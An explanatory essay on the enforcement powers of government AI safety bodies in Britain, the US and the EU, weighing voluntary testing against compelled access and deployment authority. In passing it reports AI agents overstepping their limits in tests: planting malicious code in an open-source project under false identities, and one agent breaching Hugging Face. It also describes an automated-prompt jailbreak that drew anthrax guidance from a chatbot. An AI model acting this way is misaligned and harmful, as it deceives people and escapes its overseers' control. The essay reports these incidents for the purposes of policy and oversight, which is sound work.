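# Enforcement powers and cooperation in government AI safety bodies: what labs may refuse and where authorities conflict

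## Government AI safety bodies and the powers they hold

A government AI safety body is a public organisation that examines advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and reports its findings to ministers, other agencies and usually the companies that built the models. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries. These bodies concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, known as labs, develop these models.

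Labs in Britain and the United States share unreleased models with the government voluntarily, whereas a European Union regulator can demand access and fine labs that refuse. Politicians in London and Washington are arguing over whether their governments should have similar power. The answer depends partly on what a testing body would lose if it gained that power.

### What a testing body does

These bodies mainly evaluate models, measuring what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. In October 2026, for example, Scale AI announced a test of 600 chemistry questions, developed with the American testing body, on topics that have both legitimate and harmful uses. Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot have seen them beforehand. It tested about 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The best models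 answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, and models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still usually answered it.

In other work, testers try to break a model's safeguards. A reporter for The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) watched four testers ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The testers pass such findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

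The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explains why the British government tests models that labs already test themselves. Labs' tests followed no common standard, and nobody outside the labs could verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge, because only someone who knows the correct answer can judge whether a model gives correct advice on a weapon.

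A testing body wants the model before release because release is hard to undo. Before launch, a lab can still retrain the model, tighten its safeguards or hold it back, and officials can warn hospitals and banks that a more capable hacking tool is coming. If testers get the model only at launch, the people who would misuse it get it at the same time. Release is hardest to undo for open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that a House of Commons committee heard in 2026 that nobody can reliably recall some models once copies have spread.

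### Kinds of access

A test that finds nothing may mean that the model is harmless, or that the testers could not get far enough into it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had a name for the second problem, the "evaluation-capability gap", where evaluators underestimate what a system can do. How wide the gap is depends a good deal on the access they have. From weakest to strongest, roughly:

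1. Ordinary use through an interface. Testers send prompts and read answers, as a paying customer would. This is enough for exams and for much adversarial testing, but a refusal shows only that the model refused, and leaves open whether it had the knowledge.
2. A version with safeguards reduced or removed. Labs train models to decline certain requests and put filters around them. With these off, testers see the underlying ability, which is what an attacker who defeats the safeguards would get.
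3. Reasoning traces. Many models write out intermediate working before they answer, and labs often hide or summarise it for customers. The full text can help testers see whether a model guessed, cheated, or treated the task as a test.
4. Fine-tuning. Testers train the model further on examples of their own choosing. This can strip out refusals, or bring up an ability that prompting alone did not.
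5. Internal documents. These include the lab's own test results, its records of training and its plans for launch.
6. Model weights. With a copy of the weights, testers can run, alter and inspect the model on their own machines. It is also the thing a lab can least afford to have stolen.

The order is only rough, because documents and weights provide different information. For example, a tester who has the weights but no documents does not know what the lab has already found.

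AI agents carry out many steps without a person prompting each one, so a record of those steps matters as much as the outcome. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press for *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked a flight can miss a huge mistake the agent made while booking it.

Both labs and government testers worry about secrecy. If tests run on the lab's servers, the lab may see the questions, and questions about weapons can themselves be sensitive. The department's founding paper for the British institute therefore listed tools the institute might build, including secure methods for prompting and fine-tuning models with sensitive data.

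It is hard to tell from outside how much access testers get in practice. The British AI Security Institute advertises "privileged access" to labs' development approaches, but the New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Labs may describe their methods in outline and withhold the details, but the two accounts are still hard to reconcile. Testers don't have to negotiate access to open-weight models, which give them the fullest technical access, though only after the weights are public. The American body assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai had published in June 2026.

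### A ladder of powers

A testing body can see only what its access allows, and its legal powers determine what happens if a lab declines to cooperate or if its test results are bad. Those powers range from making requests to ordering a recall.

1. Ask. The lab may say no without penalty. In a December 2026 release, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the British institute.
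2. Demand information. The lab must answer questions or hand over documents, but officials do not touch the model.
3. Compel access. The lab must let officials test the model itself, and faces a penalty if it refuses.
4. Require changes. Officials can order the lab to correct a fault, for instance by strengthening a safeguard.
5. Attach conditions to release. The model may launch only when the lab has done specified things.
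6. Block or recall. Officials can forbid a launch, or take a model off the market afterwards.

Conditions, blocks and recalls make up deployment authority, the legal power to forbid, delay, attach conditions to or reverse a release. The ladder mainly ranks powers by severity, since a body can hold one power without holding all those below it.

Two bills in the US Congress show what stronger powers might look like. One, the American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release, along with information on their training and safety tests. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days for its review, extendable by another 30, and release would generally depend on the developer carrying out its recommendations. If the government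 missed its deadline, the lab could release the model anyway, so a delay caused by slow work or understaffing would have the same effect as approval.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. It might therefore not cover the breach that prompted it, which began during a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

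### UK AISI

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) originated in a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced it that November at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, as the successor to the smaller Frontier AI Taskforce. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

The UK government deliberately gave its AI safety institute no powers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. Three years on, it still has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

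The AI Security Institute is well funded for a body in its position. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute says it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but this may be out of date, since by November 2026 the relevant Commons committee was scrutinising a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

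The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards, and the committee wants a separate regulator to hold these powers. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government tabled a clause in October for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If the clause became law, Britain could compel some form of access, though the institute would not necessarily hold that power.

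### CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as a body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration relaunched it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the accompanying statement, which said that regulation had too often used national security as a pretext.

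NIST now calls the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

The center gained no new powers when it was renamed. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes "voluntary agreements" with developers and unclassified evaluations of national-security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. A presidential order of June 2026 on testing before release kept participation voluntary. The center therefore has the same level of power as its British counterpart, but a weaker legal basis. It had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to put it into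 law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure, according to the Associated Press. In November 2026 it had no permanent head. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Some critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring more prominence and money, but neither outcome would oblige a lab to hand over anything.

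The Associated Press also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, a claim that seems too broad. Congress asked in August why reports on the safety of particular systems had stopped appearing, but NIST has since announced CAISI guidance, under the new name, on handling incidents during training and evaluation. Public testing of named models is the output in doubt, though it is also what outsiders most need.

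### The AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office in January 2024, within its directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology. The EU AI Act, which entered into force that August, made the Office responsible for supervising general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many distinct tasks and be built into many products. The Office's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

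The Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a lab to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine labs that do not comply. Labs do not generally need the Office's permission before launching a model.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced or created | November 2023 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
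| Parent | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, by its own account | NIST, Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Legal basis | No statutory powers | No statute of its own as of June 2026 | EU AI Act |
| Strongest power over a lab | Ask | Ask | Restrict, withdraw or recall |

### The trade-off

Suppose a lab is two weeks from launching a model when its staff discover that, with the safeguards off, the model can break into the software hospitals run. If no law requires the lab to report this, it must decide whether to tell the testing body.

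If the body can only make requests, the lab risks little by reporting the finding. Government testers may confirm it and help with a fix, and the lab keeps control of its launch date. But if the lab decides that the danger is tolerable, it can launch anyway, and officials can do little beyond warning the hospitals. A body with deployment authority can stop the launch, so the lab's lawyers may advise it to disclose no more than the law requires. The lab might even stop running tests that turn up such findings.

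A rough sum makes the pressures visible. Let *H* be what the body's help is worth to the lab, *D* the cost of a delayed launch and *q* the chance that telling leads to a delay. Let *p* be the chance that the body finds the capability by itself, and *F* everything the lab then loses for having kept quiet. A lab that looks only to its own interest tells when

*H* + *pF* > *qD*.

For a body without powers, *q* is close to zero, so even modest help from it can be enough reason for a lab to disclose what it knows. Authority over deployment raises *q*, which gives labs more reason to stay silent. Compelled access raises *p*, however, and penalties raise *F*, and both give labs more reason to disclose. Whether more power leads to more disclosure therefore depends on the sizes of these effects, and especially on how good the testers are at finding things nobody has told them about. Labs also have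 motives that this calculation leaves out, such as the consciences of their staff.

Disagreements about how much power a testing body should have tend to involve four questions. Does power give the body access to models, or do labs respond by keeping models where the body cannot test them? What could a lab still lawfully refuse? Does power reduce candour, meaning a lab's willingness to disclose more than the law requires, including findings that make it look bad? Whose decision prevails when the body and a data-protection, product-safety or competition authority reach conflicting decisions about a model?

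## The case for testing without enforcement powers

Defenders of voluntary testing think labs show government testers their unreleased models because the testers are skilled and cannot punish the labs. They think a body with authority over deployment would see less. British ministers use this argument to defend the system they run, and two American writers use it to propose a system that would make compulsory vetting unnecessary.

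### What British ministers say

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, set out the argument in July 2026, when the MP Charlie Maynard asked him whether it was satisfactory that UK AISI could not force companies to hand over models. Narayan replied, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), that as far as he knew, no country outside the United States was getting models before release because a statute required it. He added that, outside the United States, only Britain was getting closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI at all. He credited this to "state capacity" rather than "regulatory specification", meaning that Britain had built up expertise and worked with the companies instead of writing access into law. He did not rule out a statute, but he wanted its supporters to show that it would do better than the existing arrangement.

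A minister in the House of Lords had made the same causal claim a month earlier. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she says that the institute has early access because developers respect it, and that it concentrates on its "great relationships with frontier developers". The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that becoming a regulator would threaten the institute's standing as a trusted, independent technical body. The think tank also discusses a narrow law on frontier safety, so it seems to object more to the institute holding enforcement powers than to such powers existing.

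Narayan's two facts are not enough to establish his conclusion. When he spoke, the AI Office's enforcement powers would not take effect for more than three weeks, so he had no working example of compulsion to compare with Britain's approach. The facts do suggest that being voluntary isn't enough to get a testing body access to models, since other countries have testing bodies that, by his account, don't get them. Britain's money and expertise may explain the difference, but so may its closeness to Washington.

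His argument about leverage was stronger. He told the committee that none of the three companies is incorporated in Britain or trains its models there, though Google DeepMind fits this description less well because its headquarters are in London. A lab that disliked a British demand could launch elsewhere and delay its release in Britain.

An obvious objection to voluntary testing is that labs can refuse access whenever they like. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Press reports said the White House had asked for the models to be held back. The institute confirmed in a letter that Anthropic had not given its Mythos 5.1 model to anyone outside the United States, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test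 latest AI models, minister says*. By October, Narayan had announced that the institute was testing the latest models, but he added that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

If those reports are right, the institute's skill was irrelevant, because the objection came from another government. A British law threatening the labs with penalties might not have helped either, because the labs would then have had to choose between the British and US governments, and the US government has much more power over them.

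Ministers present their position as provisional. Narayan told Paul Sandle of Reuters in August 2026 that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, and that he cared about outcomes rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism". The government has also changed its emphasis. In July 2025 Clark answered a parliamentary question about mandatory testing by promising AI legislation (Clark, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Three months later Narayan answered a similar question by pointing to the institute's voluntary work, which by then covered more than 30 models (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

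When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology founded the institute, it argued that governments could regulate AI well only once they understood it. By that reasoning, testing without powers is a step towards law, and somebody has to decide when to move on from it. Narayan did not say in either July or August what would count as failure.

### A testing window in the United States

Dean Ball, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, and Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI programme at the University of Texas law school, made the American case in May 2026. The Trump administration was then considering a review system for frontier models. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that the president has the legal authority to impose one and think he can do without it. Their alternative runs as follows:

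1. A lab with a model that has materially new capabilities gives it to CAISI two or three weeks before general release.
2. CAISI tests it with evaluations whose methods are public.
3. If the model would expose infrastructure, local governments or businesses to attack, CAISI tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps others defend their networks.
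4. CISA's director decides whether a significant incident is likely to occur imminently. If so, the agency can spend from an emergency fund on finding weaknesses, hunting for intruders and protecting networks.

Testing in this scheme is meant to give defenders a head start, and nobody involved can stop the launch. Defenders often lack that head start because labs may know what a model can do weeks or months before the people it endangers do.

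Ball and Frazier expect labs to agree out of self-interest. They imagine a lab releasing a strong hacking model, untested, days before the November elections. If anything then went wrong with the vote, people would blame the model, and the lab would struggle to answer them. Labs also have reason to prefer a short, fixed testing window to whatever Congress might impose. Ball and Frazier end by recommending the voluntary framework as the one most likely to keep a mandatory one "off the table". Their voluntary system therefore relies partly on the threat of a compulsory one, and labs would have less reason to cooperate if Congress ruled out compulsion for good.

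Critics object that a voluntary body's findings are not binding. In the Lords exchange of June 2026, a peer said that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister replied that the government and the National Cyber Security Centre had advised companies on their defences, and that basic precautions protect against much of what the new models can do.

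Her reply is roughly what Ball and Frazier propose, and it is reasonable for hacking, because the owners of vulnerable software can patch it. It does little about the dangerous substances, because officials have no similar way to protect the public from a poison. For that risk, a warning is a much worse substitute for a power to stop the launch.

Labs say they would act on a warning anyway. According to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, an OpenAI policy head told MPs that his company would investigate at once and could pause a model's training or rollout, or cancel its release. Anthropic's representative said it would withdraw a model if British intelligence or the institute produced convincing evidence of danger, though Anthropic would still decide whether the evidence was convincing. Both men added that their companies cannot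 always switch off a model that another company hosts. A regulator ordering a recall would have the same problem.

Narayan answered the same objection by arguing that Britain cannot stop capable Chinese models either, since anyone can download them, and should therefore put its effort into resilience. This is a good argument for spending on defences, but it works against a power to stop launches only if the downloadable models are about as dangerous as the closed ones it would cover.

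### Why a lab might hold back from a regulator

Ball and Frazier cite no lab that has shut out a regulator, and Narayan gave the committee no example. Their case rests on incentives. Suppose a law now requires the lab in the earlier example, whose model can break into hospital software, to submit the model for testing and allows the testing body to block its release. The lab intends to obey, but it still has several reasons to give the body no more than the law requires.

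When a regulator tests a model, it may use the findings as grounds for blocking the launch. UK AISI's cyber tests of July 2026 show how much this could matter. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and created false identities to win over a maintainer. The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off the labs' cyber filters to see the most the models could do, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary use.

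A lab can accept tests like these as research. But if the results could stop its launch, it would want to submit only the version customers will get, with the filters on. In the hospital case, it could hand over the model and withhold the prompts and tools that made the break-in work. The testers might still find them, but would have to start from scratch.

Enforcement powers could also delay releases. A lab can plan around a testing window of two or three weeks. But if a body can withhold permission, each finding may lead to another question and another week, while a competitor launches. The lab's best response is to submit the finished model on the last lawful day and withhold its checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), even though faults may be easier to fix at that stage. A firm deadline like the one in the American AI Security Act would remove much of this risk. Voluntary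 testers can also run short of time. Maynard complained that the institute had only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a compressed testing window, though Narayan disputed that it had failed to evaluate the models.

Labs also fear that their secrets will leak. Ball and Frazier want CISA to treat what labs tell it as carefully as it treats reports of software flaws from private researchers, "lest labs conclude that cooperation invites leakage rather than partnership". A regulator could expose secrets in more ways, because it may have to give reasons for a decision, defend the decision in court or share its file with other authorities. A cautious lab could let inspectors query the model on the lab's own servers but refuse them a copy of the weights, and describe its training methods only in general terms. However, Ball and Frazier are discussing a voluntary scheme, so the fear of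 leaks is not limited to regulators, and strict confidentiality rules would help in either case.

A concession in one country can also become a precedent in others. If a British statute entitled testers to fine-tune a model, officials in Brussels or Seoul could ask for the same. Under a statute, a lab might also give each government only what its law specified and stop offering the British government extras such as full reasoning traces. A private agreement is easier to keep quiet. When a member of Parliament asked which labs had given the institute models before release, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested. This secrecy makes labs comfortable, but it also prevents Parliament from judging how good the institute's access is.

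Finally, enforcement powers may lead labs to have lawyers, rather than engineers, handle testers' questions. Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that they had been working with UK AISI and CAISI to strengthen their safeguards. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that UK AISI had earlier described "deep system access" provided by developers. Such work goes fastest when a tester can report a vulnerability to an engineer, who patches it and asks the tester to try again. If a lab's answers could be used against it, its lawyers would want to read them first. The lab would then answer only the question asked, in writing, and leave out its engineers' hunches and unfinished experiments.

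Lawyers would argue over the wording of a statute that required labs to submit models for testing. eWEEK points out that the statute would have to define whether this duty covers only the base model or also an agent with its tools, passwords and network access. If Parliament left this vague, a lab might submit only the base model and keep back the agent that customers will use.

Labs worry about leaks and precedents whatever powers the testing body has. Their fears about evidence, delay and lawyers come mostly from authority over deployment, so they are a weaker objection to a body that can only compel access. A more serious problem for the whole argument is that a lab may also withhold all of these things, and the model itself, from a voluntary body. The argument works only if labs would volunteer more to a body without enforcement powers than a law could compel them to provide, and we cannot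 tell from incentives alone whether they would.

### Regulators at the point of use

If the testing body has no enforcement powers, other bodies have to enforce the rules. Britain takes a context-based approach, in which existing regulators apply existing law wherever people use AI. For example, the medicines regulator would deal with a diagnostic tool, and the Health and Safety Executive with a machine on a factory floor. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* records Narayan telling the Commons that the government was ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use", while also building expertise in the institute and a private industry that checks AI systems. In Hansard's *Superintelligent AI*, a minister says the institute's findings will inform the existing expert regulators.

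The arrangements for this are still fairly light. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* describes a pilot advisory service run by the communications, competition, financial and data-protection regulators. According to the government's *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation?*, ministers have since written to 19 regulators, asking each to publish a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on progress every year. In its letter to the Civil Aviation Authority, the government asked the authority to remove unnecessary barriers and to produce a plan by May 2026 that includes guidance on how current rules apply to AI. These requests are at least as much about getting businesses to adopt AI as about restraining it.

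The Lords minister defended the approach on sound grounds, arguing that sector regulators are "best placed" to know the risks in their own fields. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, which otherwise criticises voluntary testing, supports her on this point. It says that evaluating a model such as GPT-4 reveals very little about the safety of a product built on it, because safety also depends on the setting and on how people behave around the product. For example, a model that occasionally invents a drug dose is a serious danger in a clinic but hardly matters in a game.

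Some harms, however, are hard to regulate at the point where a model is used. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the Substack writer oliritchie lists models that start sexual conversations with children, models that help someone hack a bank or make a biological weapon, and models that escape human control. He argues that only the developer can prevent these harms, so regulation has to apply to the developer. In the bank example, a financial regulator can make the bank improve its defences, but that doesn't change the model, and the thief is unlikely to be a regulated firm.

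The British government has accepted part of this. The policy document that describes the advisory service also sets out a case for future binding requirements on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The context-based approach is therefore a way to decide who should police a diagnostic tool, but not a strong reason to leave frontier model developers without a regulator.

### Goodwill and capture

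Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, usually through lobbying or through officials who hope for jobs in the industry. A voluntary testing body is also vulnerable because the labs can stop supplying it with models.

Honest officials might soften their findings for this reason alone. Let *V* be the public benefit of publishing a damaging result, *r* the chance that the lab responds by cutting off access, and *A* the value of that access for future testing. A body that cares only about safety will publish when

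*V* > *rA*.

A testing body that relies on a lab's goodwill has more to lose by offending the lab as its access improves. If its report is mild, outsiders cannot tell whether the model was safe or the testers were avoiding offence. A legal right of access would nearly eliminate the risk of losing access for offending the lab.

There is little evidence that this has happened to UK AISI. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that some of its staff came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that they are bound by strict non-disclosure agreements. But many took a pay cut to join, many want more government intervention in AI, and the institute has no commercial stake in the results. Its account of the July cyber tests was unflattering to Anthropic.

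Parliament has had more trouble getting the institute's attention. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away. A busy schedule could explain this as easily as regulatory capture could, but it shows that the institute's good relations with labs don't guarantee good relations with the MPs who are supposed to hold it to account.

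Giving the institute authority over deployment would not remove the danger of labs winning it over, because a lab with billions of pounds at stake in a launch has a strong reason to lobby whoever can block it. A body with a right to test models but no say over their release would be in a better position than one that depends on labs for access or one that can block launches. Labs could not cut off its access, and they would have less to gain by influencing it.

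## The case for power to compel access and stop a release

A right to test models would not let a government act on what its testers found. Supporters of stronger powers therefore want a public body that can also attach conditions to a launch or forbid it. They mainly want to protect the public, but part of their reasoning implies that labs that already cooperate would also benefit.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposals

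The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches AI and data, argued for these powers in May 2024, when UK AISI was six months old. Three of the four main labs had reportedly not given UK AISI the early access it requested. Labs that cooperated usually let testers send prompts but not examine the training data, which made it hard to tell what dangerous abilities a model might have learned. Many evaluators also told the Ada Lovelace Institute that existing tests suited companies better than the public, because labs concentrated on performance and on faults that might embarrass them.

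The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this with medicine. A drug company can help choose what a clinical trial measures, but a regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. An AI lab decides both for itself. The researchers wanted Parliament to let UK AISI and the sector regulators do three things:

1. Compel labs to hand over models, training data and documentation, along with supply-chain information such as energy use and labour practices.
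2. Block the release of models or products that "appear too unsafe". Their example was voice cloning, which fraudsters were already using.
3. Take unsafe products off the market.

They called testing without such powers "meaningless", which goes too far. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models launched, and a lab can fix a vulnerability without an order. The researchers themselves point out a weakness in the comparison with medicine. A regulator can weigh a drug's harms against its benefits because it knows what the drug is for, whereas people use a general-purpose model for thousands of things. The phrase "appear too unsafe" is also too vague for a lab to plan around or a court to apply.

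By July 2026 the organisation wanted a dedicated regulator that would compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when someone identified a harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The researchers now praised UK AISI's technical ability and saw the problem as the gap between finding a risk and preventing it. The power to set release conditions includes a power to block a release, because a lab that can't meet the conditions can't launch.

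### Parliament, campaigners and a gradual route

Two parliamentary committees asked for similar powers in the autumn of 2026, for different reasons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is mainly about discrimination, privacy and redress, and its examples include software that profiles prisoners or flags workers for discipline. The committee objects that labs can pass liability to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses are often less able to find a fault. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, it wants a single statutory regulator that could write codes of practice, require transparency and impose sanctions. It would also ban some uses, including subliminal techniques, after a public consultation on the details.

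The Commons business committee worries more about frontier models. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee wants a new regulator that could require independent checks of a lab's safety claims, pause risky training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept. The power to pause training and testing would let the regulator act on dangers that arise before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, for example, and a power that applied only at release would not have prevented it.

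ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, would turn UK AISI itself into the regulator and make it a licensing authority. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences:

- **Training.** A developer would need one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). The applicant would have to show how it would limit the risks and shut the system down.
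- **Compute.** Cloud providers and data centres would need one above 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and know who their customers were.
- **Application.** A developer who builds on a licensed model would need one, with automatic approval if the product adds no significant capability.

An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. The regulator would also enforce bans, including bans on AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks or that improve other AI systems.

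This design covers much more than the risks it is meant to control. A data centre just above the compute threshold would need about three years at full capacity to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the compute licence would cover many operators who could not train a frontier model in a useful amount of time. The ban on AI improving AI would affect work already under way at labs, where Mint reports that engineers are pursuing ways for AI systems to help develop their successors. A government could adopt the training licence without the other measures.

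Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes introducing government control over releases in stages. Labs would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later, they might have to submit a structured argument that each run was acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do. Bodies such as UK AISI would test the models, perhaps with a copy of the weights. Regulators could eventually use those tests to decide whether a high-risk model may launch. This sequence would give officials practice at judging evidence before they had to make release decisions.

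### An American bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act shows what compelled access looks like in legal drafting. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Its main provisions are these:

1. It covers developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train.
2. On request, a developer must give the Department of Energy whatever its evaluation programme needs. This may include the model's code, training data and weights, and details of its architecture and training.
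3. The department runs standardised and classified tests, including simulated attacks, and reports the results to the developer.
4. Nobody may deploy a covered model in interstate or foreign commerce without meeting these duties.
5. Anyone who breaks the rules pays at least $1 million for each day of the violation.
6. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

Under this bill, a lab that has taken part in the programme can launch its model even if the tests go badly. The bill therefore compels access and uses the ban on deployment to punish refusal. It also requires the department to plan a permanent system, which could be stricter. The minimum fine might not deter a company that earns billions, but the fine could be higher, and a lab that paid it would still be breaking the law every day it kept the model on sale.

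The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### China's check before public launch

China already operates a gate. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and require a security assessment and a filing for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice that includes most public chatbots. A company goes through roughly these steps:

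1. It assesses its service against a technical standard, or pays someone else to. The 2024 version listed 31 risks, from content that offends against "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy.
2. It samples its training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.
3. It tests the model's answers. At least 90% of a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and at most 5% of a set that it ought to answer.
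4. It files the results with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which involves the national office. Officials may question the model themselves.
5. Once the regulator accepts the filing, the company can offer the service to the public.

Although it is called a filing, the procedure works much like a licence because officials can withhold acceptance. Companies comply because the authorities can suspend a service that skips the procedure, and because their staff, offices and most of their customers are in China. Their domestic competitors must also file.

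China's example is limited evidence about frontier safety. The assessment mostly covers what a chatbot tells its users, which is easier to sample than whether an agent could hack into a hospital's network. The measures also exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public. But China's example does show that companies will accept a required assessment before release in a market too valuable to leave.

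### Why a cooperative lab might want compulsion

Suppose two labs each have a model ready and the government asks both to wait three weeks for tests. The tests are worth £10 million to each lab, because testers may find faults before customers do. If only one lab waits, it loses £40 million of business to the other. Each lab's gain or loss, in millions of pounds, is as follows.

| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
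|---|---|---|
| Lab waits for the tests | 10 | −30 |
| Lab launches untested, no fine | 40 | 0 |
| Lab launches untested, £50 million fine | −10 | −50 |

Without a fine, each lab does better by launching, whatever its rival does, so both launch and gain nothing. Each would have been £10 million better off if both had waited. The fine makes waiting the better choice for each lab, whatever the other does. A lab that wanted to cooperate no longer loses business by being the first to hold back, and if both labs understand these incentives, the government never has to collect the fine.

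In symbols, let *H* again be the worth of the testing body's help and *F* the penalty. Let *L* be the business a lab loses to a rival that doesn't wait, and *p* the chance that the government catches a lab that skips the tests. A lab waits when

*H* + *pF* > *L*.

A launch is public, so the probability *p* of detecting a violation is close to 1 and a moderate fine is enough. A fine does less to make labs candid, because the government may never learn what a lab's own staff found. A shared obligation is therefore a good way to get models to testers, but it may not get labs to volunteer bad news.

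Some of the evidence MPs heard is consistent with this. Labs told the Commons business committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Former employees described commercial pressure. According to oliritchie, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has said that if a change in one company's self-regulation matters this much, the subject ought to be regulated.

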